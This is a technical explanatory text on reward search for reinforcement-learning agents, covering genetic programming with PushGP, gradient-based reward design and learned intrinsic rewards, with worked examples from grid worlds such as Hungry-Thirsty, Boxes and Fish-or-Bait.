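The table compares this child with the best reward that Singh and colleagues found by exhaustive search.

| State | (1 − h) − 0.04·t | Best reward from exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, thirsty | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Both rewards have a thirst penalty of 0.04 while the agent is hungry. In the child, both values for a hungry agent are 0.01 too high, which probably matters because small negative rewards make a Q-learning agent explore. A mutation that changed the 1 to 0.99 would correct both.

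The bottom rows differ more. An agent that has just eaten is still free of thirst nine times out of ten, so a meal is worth about 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 on average under the exhaustive-search reward, and nearly 1 under the child. Relative to the value of a meal, the child's penalty for thirst is therefore only about half as large. A simulation is needed to tell whether this reduces the number of meals.

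This crossover also depended on luck. Each parent has five nodes, so if the system chooses among them evenly, the probability of picking the 0 in parent A and the multiplication in parent B is 1/5 × 1/5, or 4 per cent. Most other choices produce a worse expression. For example, replacing the h with −0.04 × t gives (1 + 0.04·t) + 0, which rewards thirst regardless of food. Genetic programming still works despite many bad children because it makes hundreds per generation and breeds mainly from the good ones.

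### Push and PushGP

Niekum used PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language called Push. *Push 3.0 Programming Language Description* (Spector, Perry and colleagues, 2004) describes Push as meant mainly for evolved programs rather than ones people write.

A Push program is a sequence of items. The interpreter works through them in order and keeps its data on stacks, piles on which the last item added is the first to come off. There is one stack for each type of data, such as whole numbers, decimal numbers and true-or-false values. A number in the program goes onto the matching stack. An instruction takes its arguments from the top of the stack and puts the result back. The child from the crossover above could be the Push program

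`1.0 h float_sub t 0.04 float_mult float_sub`

For a hungry and thirsty agent, with h = 1 and t = 1, it runs as follows:

| Item | Decimal stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 |
| h | 1, 1 |
| float_sub | 0 |
| t | 0, 1 |
| 0.04 | 0, 1, 0.04 |
| float_mult | 0, 0.04 |
| float_sub | −0.04 |

The number left on top, −0.04, is the reward.

With this design, almost any change to a Push program produces another program that runs. If the stack holds too few arguments for an instruction, the interpreter skips it. For example, if a mutation deletes the 1.0, the first float_sub has only h on its stack and does nothing, so the program computes h − 0.04·t. This is a bad reward because it rewards the agent for being hungry, but the search can still score it and discard it.

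In trees, swapping whole subtrees is just as safe as long as every value is a number. With several data types, a swap could put a true-or-false value where addition needs a number, so the designer has to label every primitive with its types and restrict crossover and mutation to replacements of the matching type. Push needs no such rules because each instruction takes its inputs only from stacks of the right type.

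Push programs can also contain conditions, loops and subroutines, and can modify their own code as they run. An evolved loop may never end, so the interpreter stops after a set number of steps and uses whatever is on the stack. In one of Spector and McPhee's examples, a program that would otherwise add 1 forever is stopped at the limit and returns 199. A reward search needs such a limit because the reward program runs at each of the agent's 75,000 steps, and one endless loop would stall the run.

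Niekum chose PushGP partly because it can in principle search all computable functions. But as Spector and McPhee point out, evolution won't necessarily find a program just because the language can express it. It's also unclear how much of this power the reward experiments used. In his genetic programming bibliography, William Langdon notes that the programs in the journal article by Niekum and colleagues handled only decimal numbers, which made the system much like ordinary tree-based genetic programming. The experiments are therefore better evidence for evolving formulas than for evolving programs with loops and memory.

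### The nested search

For rewards, the expensive part of genetic programming is the scoring. With sizes chosen for illustration, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
population = 200 random reward expressions

repeat for 50 generations:
    draw 30 environments at random
    for each expression R in the population:
        for each environment E:
            start a fresh agent that has learned nothing
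            repeat for 75,000 steps:
                the agent acts in E
                the agent learns from the reward R(state)
            fitness[E] = number of steps spent not hungry
        score[R] = average of the 30 fitness values
    remember the best expression so far
    choose parents by tournament, using score
    next population = children made by crossover,
                      mutation and copying

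return the best expression found
```

The agent's lifetime is the inner loop, and everything around it is the outer loop. The agent's Q values disappear at the end of each lifetime, and only the reward expression carries over. Bai and colleagues criticise evolutionary methods that restart the learner in every generation, because these methods discard what earlier learners found out. They describe an alternative, population-based training, in which new agents inherit trained networks. That saves time when the aim is one good agent. The aim of this kind of reward search, however, is to find a reward from which a new agent learns well. If the agent inherited its Q values, a poor reward could score well because of what the agent had learned under a better one.

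Restarting every time is expensive. The illustrative run comes to

200 expressions × 50 generations × 30 environments × 75,000 steps = 22.5 billion steps.

A computer that simulates a million steps per second would take a little over six hours. The 6,000 lifetimes within a generation are independent, so many computers can run them in parallel. But a physical robot taking ten steps per second would need 71 years, and a slow simulator is nearly as impractical. The method therefore needs a fast simulation that resembles the agent's real environment.

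This genetic programming run takes more computation than an exhaustive search of Hungry-Thirsty, because it would score 10,000 expressions, while the grid of Singh and colleagues has 3,240 rewards. Scoring the whole grid, with 30 lifetimes per reward and one setting of the learning parameters, would take 7.3 billion steps. Genetic programming saves work only when the set of possible rewards is too large to list.

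### How noise misleads selection

The average of 30 lifetimes is only an estimate of a reward's true fitness, because agents explore at random, moves sometimes fail, and layouts vary in difficulty. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, a technical report on a different way of searching for rewards, Dabney and Barto (2010) single out the layouts as a problem in Hungry-Thirsty. The walls put the food and water much further apart in some layouts than in others, so an agent that happens to get several easy ones can look better than it is.

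Suppose fitness varies from one lifetime to the next with a standard deviation of 1,000 meals, and that reward A is truly better than reward B by 100 meals. If each gets its own 30 random lifetimes, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

$$1000 \times \sqrt{2/30} \approx 258.$$

The true difference is well under half of that, so B scores higher about 35 per cent of the time. When this happens in a tournament, the search breeds from the wrong parent. Reducing the risk to 5 per cent would require about 540 lifetimes per reward, 18 times as many.

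Dabney and Barto address this by testing all the rewards on the same sample of environments. If layouts account for 80 per cent of the variance and affect both rewards equally, the standard error falls to about 115 and the chance of ranking the two rewards in the wrong order falls to 19 per cent, with no extra computation. Hungry-Thirsty has only 12 layouts, so a designer could instead run each of them three times, which eliminates the variance from sampling layouts. In larger problems, drawing a new sample for every generation, as in the pseudocode, is safer because a search that reuses the same 30 environments may settle on rewards that suit only those environments.

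Selecting a slightly worse parent by mistake sometimes does little harm, because its children may still be good. Noise matters more late in a search, when the remaining expressions differ in fitness by less than the error in their estimates. Selection is then close to random, and testing a few finalists over more lifetimes helps more than running more generations at 30 lifetimes each.

### Niekum's first experiment

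Niekum tried PushGP on Hungry-Thirsty in the two-page conference paper of 2010. The grid world was small enough for him to compare the evolved rewards with the task reward and with the best reward from exhaustive search. He varied the inputs that the reward programs could use:

- With two inputs, hunger and thirst, the programs had the same information as the exhaustive search. The evolved reward produced more fitness over a lifetime than the best exhaustive-search reward, which in turn beat the task reward.
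- With four inputs, hunger, thirst and the agent's x and y position, the evolved reward was slightly better again.
- In two further runs Niekum added distractors, inputs that contained only random whole numbers from 0 to 4. There were two distractors in one run and four in the other. The search slowed down relatively little.

The two-input result is modest. Niekum attributes it to genetic programming being able to use any numerical value, whereas the exhaustive search could try only preset ones. A reward that depends on two yes-or-no inputs is a table of four numbers, whatever formula produces it, so a finer grid or any method that adjusts four numbers could have found an equally good reward. The result shows that PushGP works as an optimiser, but not that searching over expressions was necessary.

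The other runs are a better test of how genetic programming searches a large space. The grid has 36 squares, so a table with one reward for each combination of hunger, thirst and position has 144 entries. With ten possible values per entry, there are 10¹⁴⁴ possible tables. Two distractors multiply the number of entries by 25, and four multiply it by 625. No exhaustive search could cover that many tables, but an expression such as (1 − h) − 0.04·t stays the same length no matter how many other inputs are available.

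Niekum also plotted the fitness of the best reward found so far against the number of generations. The four-input search was behind the two-input search until around the tenth generation and ahead of it from then on. This is expected, because extra inputs add more useless expressions, so good ones take longer to find, but the best expressions in the larger set are at least as good as those in the smaller one. A designer who stopped after five generations would have concluded that including position did not help.

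Selection can also explain why the distractors did so little damage. An expression that adds a random number to the reward makes it harder for the agent to learn which actions are good, so the agent earns less fitness and the expression has fewer offspring. Selection therefore filters out irrelevant inputs without anyone having to identify them, though some agent lifetimes are wasted testing expressions that use them. There were only four distractors, and the search would be much harder for a robot with hundreds of sensor readings.

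The text of the conference paper doesn't give the population size, the number of independent runs or a significance test, and Niekum calls the results early. A plot of the best reward so far can also never fall, and some of its rise may come from lucky estimates. According to Langdon's notes on the journal article, the improvement in the unchanging version of Hungry-Thirsty was statistically significant but seemed slight, and the gains were larger in changing environments and for short-lived agents. Unfortunately, the conference paper doesn't print the evolved expressions. Readable formulas are one of the method's attractions, and these would have shown how the agent's position was useful. They may, for example, have included a small bonus for being in a corner, since every layout has its food and water in corners.

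### Replacing the task reward or adding to it

Descriptions of this work differ on whether the evolved expression was the agent's whole reward. Niekum's conference paper suggests that it replaced the task reward. He describes rewards that define a new problem, easier than the original but with a closely related solution, and contrasts them with shaping rewards, which the agent can "learn away". He also compares evolved rewards with the task reward as alternatives. The abstract of the journal article also uses the phrase "alternate reward functions". But in his notes on the same article, Langdon describes the evolved program as a "shaping" function that the experimenters added to the usual reward.

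Replacement is the more likely reading of the conference experiment because the experimenter's own words support it. The journal article's abstract conflicts with the notes and isn't specific enough to settle the question.

In principle, the search can find the same rewards whether the evolved expression is added to the task reward or replaces it. If R_T is the task reward, an agent can receive a reward R directly or as R_T plus the expression R − R_T, and a search that can build one of these expressions can usually build the other. The choice does affect how soon the search finds a given reward. With addition, a program that returns 0 already gives the agent the task reward, and −0.04·t is enough to produce the child from the worked example. With replacement, the search also has to find a term that rewards meals. Addition is therefore a sensible default when the task reward is a reasonable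 start, but unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

Other researchers have used genetic programming for rewards in both roles. *Evolutionary approach of reward function for reinforcement learning using genetic programming* (2011) uses it to construct reward functions for learning robots, aiming to avoid manual trial and error. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, uses it for reward shaping, where the evolved reward gives the agent extra information about the task.

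### Tuning the numbers in a fixed formula

Instead of evolving a formula, a designer can write one with adjustable weights and let the computer tune them. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya tuned the weights of a potential-based shaping reward this way for agents that had to capture food. Like genetic programming, their method needs only a fitness score for each candidate, but it searches a much smaller set of candidates.

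The difficulty is that the designer has to guess the right formula. A natural choice for Hungry-Thirsty would be a weighted sum, w₀ + w₁·h + w₂·t. No weights can reproduce the best exhaustive-search reward, because thirst lowers that reward by 0.04 when the agent is hungry and raises it by 0.5 when it is not. The exact formula is

0.5 − 0.51·h + 0.5·t − 0.54·h·t,

and it needs the product h·t. Genetic programming can put the two inputs together by itself, while an evolutionary search over weights can use the product only if the designer thought of it. In this case the loss may be small, since the agent is so rarely not hungry.

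Gradient methods also tune a fixed formula, but with far fewer lifetimes. They calculate how fitness would respond to a small change in each weight, then move all the weights in the direction that raises it. Sorg developed such a method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), for agents that plan a few steps ahead. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with a list of weights β. The planner turns the reward into a score Q(a; β) for each action a, and the agent chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities μ(a) for higher scores. Sorg's calculation uses the formula

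$$\nabla_{\beta}\,\mu(a) = \tau\,\mu(a)\Bigl[\nabla_{\beta} Q(a;\beta) - \sum_{b}\mu(b)\,\nabla_{\beta} Q(b;\beta)\Bigr]$$

where ∇ᵦ is the rate of change for each weight, and τ sets how strongly the agent prefers high scores. Raising a weight makes an action more likely if it raises that action's score by more than the average. The planner can work out these rates while it computes the scores. PGRD keeps a fading record of the weight changes that would have made recent actions more likely, and whenever the agent earns some task reward, it moves the weights in that direction.

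All of this happens within one lifetime. Sorg criticizes genetic programming for using a separate lifetime to test each candidate and for ignoring what the designer knows about the agent. PGRD's computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights. In one experiment, it tuned 324 weights for the bird that hunts worms and brought birds with short planning horizons close to the best possible performance. In another, the bird's fixed model of the world wrongly left out the walls between the corridors. PGRD found rewards that made up for this error too, although it took more than ten times as long.

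PGRD's performance still depended on the features it was given. When the bird couldn't see the worm from a distance, it performed poorly with separate weights for every observation and action. It did much better with a formula that also included the time since it had last visited each place. PGRD could choose the weight for that feature but couldn't have invented it. Genetic programming would have needed help too, since it can use the bird's past only if the designer supplies it as an input or provides a memory.

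Dabney and Barto applied a gradient method to learning agents instead of planners. They recorded one full lifetime and worked backwards from the final fitness to the actions, then to the Q values, and then to the rewards behind them. In Hungry-Thirsty, they started from random negative rewards and needed a little over 100 lifetimes, which took minutes. At 75,000 steps each, 100 lifetimes come to 7.5 million steps, a three-thousandth of the number in the illustrative genetic programming run. The resulting reward did almost as well as the best one found by exhaustive search, and slightly worse than one they had written by hand, which gave 1 for a meal and −0.1 for everything else.

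In a second grid world, where the agent gets its food by opening boxes, the gradient method found a reward within 30 lifetimes that earned a total fitness of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the exhaustive-search reward and 11,847 for the hand-written one. The agent learned very quickly in some of the environments and hardly at all in others, which is acceptable if the fitness function is an average. A designer who wants reliable agents would have to include reliability in the fitness function, whichever search method they use.

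In addition to a score, gradient methods require the designer to know how the agent learns or plans, and each step of that process has to respond smoothly to the weights. PGRD also needs a task reward that arrives during the agent's life, while genetic programming can use a single number at the end, such as whether the agent ever had an accident. Dabney and Barto's method can't improve the reward after a lifetime with zero fitness, because there is no gradient to follow. When this happened in Hungry-Thirsty, they changed the reward at random and tried again. Both gradient methods can also stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the reward worse even though a very different reward would be better. Dabney and Barto found more local optima in more complex environments.

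Genetic programming avoids some of these local optima, since one crossover can add or remove a whole term. In a small world with a finite number of states, a full table of rewards can represent any reward function that an expression can, and a gradient method will usually fill in the table faster. Expressions are worth the slower search when the table would be huge or the inputs are continuous, and when the designer doesn't know which inputs belong together. A designer could also combine the methods, using genetic programming to find the form of the reward and then a gradient method to set its constants, which crossover and mutation find only by chance. Dabney and Barto suggest a similar combination, in which a global search moves their gradient method out of local optima.

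## Three classes of problem where reward search helps

Reward search requires simulating many agent lifetimes, so it makes sense only where the reward it finds clearly beats the task reward. Niekum and colleagues thought it might be particularly useful for three classes of problem: distributions of environments, in which each agent gets a randomly drawn environment; nonstationary environments, which change during the agent's lifetime; and problems with short agent lifetimes. Consistent with this, their gains in Hungry-Thirsty were larger when environments changed and lifetimes were short.

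Reward search helps in all three classes because a reward function outlasts the agent that learns from it. Some useful fact holds in every agent's lifetime, but an agent that starts with no knowledge needs much of its lifetime to discover it. The outer loop covers thousands of lifetimes and can build that fact into the reward. A searched reward adds little when an agent has plenty of time in one unchanging world, because the agent can discover the fact itself.

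### Distributions of environments

In Hungry-Thirsty, the search scores each reward by the agent's average performance over the 12 layouts, which favours rewarding behaviour that helps in every layout. The food is in any given corner in only three of the 12 layouts, so a bonus for standing in that corner would draw the agent away from its food in the other nine. Drinking makes eating possible in all 12, so a bonus for drinking always helps if it is the right size.

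Singh and colleagues describe two kinds of adaptation. The reward function captures what is the same in every environment, and the value function captures what is particular to the agent's own environment. Here, the reward made the agent look for water, but the agent had to learn where the water was. The researchers plotted one agent's learned policy, which took it back and forth along the corridor between its food and its water. The policy was mostly random in the two rooms off that route, where the agent seldom went.

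Thirst is a simple thing to build into a reward. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, tried to find rewards that hold more complicated knowledge. Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, a network with a memory, which receives the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes, and outputs a reward at each step. The fitness is the discounted total of the task reward over a lifetime of many episodes. They improved the network by gradient ascent instead of evolution, using

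$$\nabla_{\eta} J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,G\;\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)\;\nabla_{\eta}\theta\,\bigr]$$

where η stands for the weights of the reward network and θ for the parameters of the agent's policy π. The last factor measures how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy that the agent learned. The middle factor measures how that change in the policy affects the probability of the action the agent took. G is the task reward from then until the end of the agent's life, so rewards that led to profitable actions become stronger. A life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace the effect through, so Zheng and colleagues followed it through a limited number and trained a second network to estimate the rest of G.

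In one of their grid worlds, Random ABC, the agent can collect three objects. At the start of each life, the value of A comes from the range −1 to 1, the value of B from −0.5 to 0, and the value of C from 0 to 0.5. The values then stay fixed for that life. B is never worth collecting. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that knew only the averages and collected one object per episode would always take C. It could do better by trying A once. If C turns out to be worth c, the better of the two objects is worth (1 + c)²/4 on average, and averaging over the possible values of c gives

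$$2\int_{0}^{0.5}\frac{(1+c)^2}{4}\,dc \approx 0.40.$$

Trying A loses the agent 0.25 on average, but knowing its value gains about 0.15 in every later episode, so the agent recovers the loss after two more episodes. The reward that Zheng and colleagues found produces this behaviour by penalising B throughout, rewarding visits to A and C in the first few episodes, and then rewarding only the better of the two. An agent trained on it came close to a near-optimal strategy that the researchers had designed by hand.

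In a harder version, Key-Box, the agent must collect a key before it can open a box and get the object's value. The key has no value, and everything moves to a new place in each episode, which gives more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, but agents trained on the searched reward did, because the key was needed in every life. The key has the same role as the water in Hungry-Thirsty.

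A searched reward can also fit the distribution better than a general-purpose exploration bonus. In Empty Rooms, a hidden goal stays in one place throughout each life of 200 episodes. Bonuses for novelty or curiosity kept the agent exploring even after it had found the goal. The searched reward encouraged the agent to visit new places only until it found the goal, since none of the lives in the search had contained a second one.

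None of the comparison agents carried knowledge from one lifetime to the next, so the experiments show that a reward can store such knowledge, but not that it is the best way to store it. The experiments also used small grid worlds designed for them.

The benefit disappears if the environments have nothing useful in common, or if what they share is so easy that each agent learns it immediately. It also shrinks when the environments require opposite behaviour. If water were poisonous in half the layouts, no fixed bonus for drinking would suit them all, and the reward would need an input that distinguished the two kinds.

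### Reusing rewards across tasks

Such an input is available when the designer tells the agent what the new task is. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) studies an agent that faces a long sequence of tasks and is told what each one is. The agent learns a rule that turns a description of each task into a suitable agent reward, instead of using one reward for all of them.

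The test world has the same three corridors and moving food as the world of Sorg's bird, plus a shelter in a fixed place. The shelter breaks with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays broken until the agent comes back. Each task sets a reward between 0 and 1 for eating and a penalty between 0 and −1 for every step on which the shelter is broken. The agent should roam the corridors if only food counts and stay at the shelter if only the shelter counts.

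The agent knows the rules of the world perfectly but plans only two steps ahead, so it often can't foresee a meal. Its reward is

$$R(s) = R_T(s) + \theta\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{n(s)}\Bigr)$$

where R_T is the task reward and n(s) is the number of steps since the agent last visited its current location. A positive θ sends the agent to places it has not seen for a while, and a negative θ keeps it near places it has just visited. During each task, Sorg's gradient method PGRD adjusts θ. When the task ends, the agent stores the final θ along with the task's two numbers. For a new task, it starts from a weighted average of the stored values, in which similar tasks count for more.

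Guo and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One used only the task reward, one tuned θ afresh for every task, and one started each task with the θ from the end of the previous task. Over 100 sequences of 200 tasks, the agent with the mapping earned the most reward and the agent with only the task reward earned the least. The mapping takes some computation time, but the other agents could not catch up by using that time to plan more deeply. After 50 tasks, the mapping broadly resembled the best values from a brute-force search. It discouraged exploration when the shelter mattered most and encouraged it when food did.

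The same method worked in a simulated computer network, in which each router chooses where to send the next packet of data. Between tasks, the size of the penalties for delay, lost packets and power use changed, the packets' destinations changed, or both did. The agents with the reward mapping did best in all three cases. One of the methods they beat kept a library of old policies and started each new task from the most suitable one. It came second when only the penalties changed, the case it was designed for.

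These agents had complete models of their worlds, so the results concern weak planning more than slow learning. But the idea would carry over to genetic programming. If the primitives included the two numbers that define a task, an evolved expression could give a different reward for each task, and the search would need to run only once for the whole family of tasks.

Shaping can also transfer knowledge between tasks. Sorg describes a system by Konidaris and Barto (2006) that learned a value function from features shared by a sequence of tasks and gave it to the agent in each new task as a potential-based reward. This method has the same safeguards and limits as other potential-based shaping.

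### Changing environments

A nonstationary environment changes its rules or rewards during the agent's life, which makes some of what the agent has learned false. Suppose an agent chooses one of three objects in each episode. A gives a reward of 1, B gives −0.5 and C gives −1, and the agent has learned these values correctly. Then A and C swap rewards. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimate for A is −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ after n visits following the swap, so it takes 14 visits to fall below the estimate for B. The agent then switches to B, not C, because its estimate for C is still −1.

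The agent can correct that value only by choosing C at random. If it picks at random among the three objects in one episode out of ten, it chooses C this way about once in 30 episodes. It needs three such visits, which take about 90 episodes, before C looks better than B. If the objects swap every 250 episodes, the agent spends more than a third of that time on the wrong objects.

A reward function can help here because learning does not overwrite it. Q values reflect what has worked so far, so they go out of date when the environment changes. A reward for an activity stays the same, and it can keep the agent practising that activity before it has brought any benefit. This works only if the activity is useful after the change.

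Singh and colleagues tested an extreme case in Boxes, a grid world where Dabney and Barto later tried their gradient method. Boxes has the same rooms and barriers as Hungry-Thirsty, but two of the four corners contain boxes. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent can eat the food only during that step, because the food then escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness.

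In what they called the constant condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food at all in the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards that could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. This was the best one for the step condition:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
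| Not hungry, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 |

During the first half of its life the agent is always hungry, so only the last two rows apply. Opening a box improves the reward by 0.04 for one step. This is enough to teach the agent where the boxes are and how to open them, although opening them achieves nothing yet. When food arrives, the agent almost immediately begins to collect it at a nearly constant rate.

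With a task reward, which can depend only on hunger, every step of the first half gives the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action and has to learn everything after step 10,000. Its fitness rose slowly at first, then faster as it learned that opening boxes leads to food. The long wait probably hurt learning too. If every hungry step gives −0.05, all the Q values drift towards −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5 while there is no food. By then the negative rewards no longer push the agent to explore.

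The best reward also led the agent to use both boxes. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the nearest other corner is at least five moves away, so the agent can visit the second box while it waits for the first. The task reward helped the agent less in learning this, and with that reward the agent kept both boxes open much less often.

Boxes was a favourable test because the search exposed every candidate to the same change at the same point. The effect of a shaping reward or a shrinking exploration bonus might have faded by step 10,000. Sorg cites a better bonus for detecting changes, which Sutton gave in 1990 to an agent whose model assumed an unchanging world. It rewarded actions the agent had not taken recently, so the agent kept rechecking places it had already explored and could discover that they had changed.

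Sometimes the change reverses what the agent should do, so rewarding one activity for life is not enough. The earlier example of swapping objects follows an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which A and C swapped values every 250 episodes over a lifetime of 1,000 episodes. Their agents learned by policy gradient, not Q-learning, but agents with the task reward were also slow to recover after each swap, while those with the searched reward recovered quickly.

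The network's weights did not change during a life, but its memory let it give different rewards for the same object at different times. A few episodes before a swap, it began to penalise the agent for collecting the object that was still best. The agent's choices became more random, and it was less committed to the old object when the swap came. During the search, the swaps came at the same times in every life, so the network could learn the schedule. The experiment provides no evidence that the network could have prepared the agent for a swap at a random time, although a reward based on recent results might still help an agent recover from one.

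The network needed its memory for this. When Zheng and colleagues gave it only the current time step as input, the agents did much worse. In three of the four worlds, including the one with the swaps, they also did worse when the search maximised the score of single episodes instead of whole lives. A single-episode score counts a useful experiment with a bad object as a failure. Like the network without memory, an evolved expression such as (1 − h) − 0.04·t always gives the same reward for the same state. To reproduce the behaviour before a swap, genetic programming would need an input such as the number of episodes so far, or a way to store information between steps.

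### Rewards that evolve in open-ended worlds

If the changes continue and nobody can list them in advance, a reward fixed for an agent's whole life may be too rigid. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that real organisms' goals emerge from within and change with their surroundings, and that fixed reward functions limit how well simulated agents can adapt. Bailey's simulations combine learning agents with a simplified form of evolution. The agents live on a single timeline and cannot replay past choices, whereas the nested search restarts for every test.

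*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) also replaces the separate tests with one continuing population. Agents are born and die in a shared simulation, and offspring inherit their parents' rewards with small mutations. Rewards spread if the agents that have them survive and reproduce, so no designer has to calculate a fitness score. The paper uses a distinction from neuroscience between liking, wanting and learning. Liking corresponds to the reward function, wanting to the learned policy, and learning to the updating of values. Offspring inherit only liking, so rewards are inherited and behaviour is learned, as in Hungry-Thirsty.

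*Habitats* (2026) evolves rewards written as short Python programs. Each program can use the action, the states before and after it, and other data from the environment. The population consists of reward programs, each paired with the policy trained on it. A pair that survives a generation keeps its policy unchanged, and only new rewards need new policies, which takes much less training than the nested search. The programs can store information between steps but lose it at the end of each episode, so they could not, for instance, count the episodes until the next swap in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

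Work of this kind is about how goals arise and change, often without a designer setting a fixed standard of success, so it is weak evidence for reward search as an engineering method. If the population's goals can drift, agents may survive better in the simulation without getting better at anything the designer wants.

### Short lifetimes

A short-lived agent has to accumulate fitness while it is still learning. If it would master the best policy for the task too late to use it, it should learn something easier. Sorg demonstrated this in a grid world called Fish-or-Bait, where the best reward changes with the length of the agent's life.

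The world is a 6 × 6 grid with barriers. There is an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and of fish in the bottom right. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. Eating a worm gives a task reward of 0.04 and eating a fish gives 1. The agent can eat worms on the spot, but it can eat a fish only if it is carrying a worm as bait. For each fish, it has to fetch a new worm and carry it to the other corner without eating it. Fitness is the sum of the task rewards over the agent's lifetime.

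The agents used Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a random action on one step in ten. The candidate rewards assigned one number to each of three states: just ate a fish, just ate a worm, or neither. Sorg tried 39 values for each number, which makes 59,319 combinations, and repeated the search for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in increments of 1,000. The results fell into three ranges:

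| Lifetime in steps | Reward for a worm | Reward for a fish | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | Small and positive | None | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Large and positive | Large and negative | Worms |
| 26,000 or more | Large and negative | Large and positive | Fish |

The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lives for less than that, the reward for fish makes no difference, because the agent won't live to collect it. If it lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to make up for the worms it missed. The best reward therefore penalises fish heavily, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. If the agent lives for at least 26,000 steps, fishing is worth learning, and the best reward penalises eating worms so that the agent doesn't eat its bait on the way.

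A rough calculation gives a similar switching point. An agent that sits and eats worms earns up to 0.04 per step. Suppose that an agent that learns to fish earns nothing for 12,000 steps and then earns r per step. The two earn the same over T steps if

$$0.04\,T = r\,(T - 12{,}000).$$

For T = 26,000, r is about 0.074, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. The shortest possible round trip takes 12 steps: five moves each way, one step to pick up the worm and one to eat the fish. A few random actions and detours per trip would account for the difference.

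The agent's limits matter as well as its lifespan. Sorg found that the switch from worms to fish came later for agents that took random actions more often. There are six actions, so an agent that acts at random on one step in ten has a 1 in 60 chance per step of eating its bait by accident. It still has the worm after five steps 92 per cent of the time. If half of its actions are random, that falls to 65 per cent, and the random moves also lengthen the trip. Fishing is then harder to learn and less productive, so the agent needs a longer life for it to be worthwhile.

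Sorg compared the searched rewards with the best version of the task reward for each lifetime length. Each version added a different constant to all the rewards, which changes how much the agent explores but not how the designer ranks fish, worms and hunger. With the best version, agents did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, when the best constant became low enough to make the reward for a worm slightly negative. In lifetimes of 26,000 to 40,000 steps, agents with the searched reward fished while the others still ate worms.

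Agents did better with the searched reward than with the task reward at every lifetime. The lead was small up to 25,000 steps, where both sets of agents ate worms, then rose sharply and stayed at about 450 from 40,000 steps. A very short-lived agent can learn only the easy behaviour, and the task reward is good enough for that. The searched reward helped most when an agent could learn the better behaviour within its lifetime but would not have done so with the task reward alone.

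In very long lives, the advantage becomes negligible relative to the total. Suppose an agent with the task reward takes τ steps to reach the best possible performance, then earns ρ per step for the rest of a life of T steps. If its fitness never goes down, another reward can add at most ρτ, or τ/T of the highest possible total. An agent that masters its task in 10,000 steps can lose at most 10 per cent of that total over 100,000 steps, and 1 per cent over a million. In Fish-or-Bait, a lead of 450 equals the fitness gained in about 6,000 steps of fishing. If the lead stayed the same in a life of a million steps, it would be about 0.6 per cent of the total.

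Guo and colleagues saw a similar decline when they varied the average length of the tasks in the world with the shelter. The agent that started each task with a reward based on its earlier tasks always beat the agent that tuned its reward afresh, but the ratio of their scores fell as the average task length rose from 50 to 200 to 500 steps. Longer tasks gave the second agent more time to make up for a poor starting reward. The agent that kept the reward from its previous task beat the agent that started afresh when tasks averaged 50 steps, but lost to it at 500. In longer tasks, the reward became more closely fitted to the current task and less suitable for the next.

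### When the search is unlikely to pay

Reward search helps least when there is one stable environment and the agent has ample time to learn. Learning the task directly takes only a small part of the agent's lifetime, and no reward can save more time than that. The search also requires an accurate simulation of the environment, and a designer who has one can more simply train a single agent in it and copy the finished policy.

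The number of agents that will use the reward also matters. The illustrative search of 22.5 billion steps in Hungry-Thirsty uses as much experience as 300,000 full lifetimes. If the reward it finds saves each new agent 10,000 steps of poor performance, 2.25 million agents would have to use it to save as many steps as the search used. Simulated steps may be far cheaper than real ones, and if a real step costs a thousand times as much, 2,250 agents are enough. A manufacturer of household robots could reach that number, but a laboratory with one robot arm is unlikely to.

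Even when there are many environments, a designer can search for an adaptive policy instead of a reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their rewards with two methods that do this. RL² uses many lives to train a policy with a memory, so that the policy learns to explore a new world and use what it finds. MAML finds a starting policy that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Both performed well from the first episode because their agents had already learned to move around the grid. An agent with a searched reward starts with a random policy, so it has to learn this too. That agent eventually did about as well as RL² and better than MAML, but RL² did better over the whole life.

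The searched reward did better than the transferred policies when the agent changed. In one test, Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls, so that left meant right and up meant down. Both transferred policies did badly because they had learned to take particular actions. New agents trained on the old reward still learned the task, because that reward depended on where the agent went and not on which action took it there. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for Q-learning agents, although the search had used a different learning algorithm. Neither transferred policy could run in those two cases without changes.

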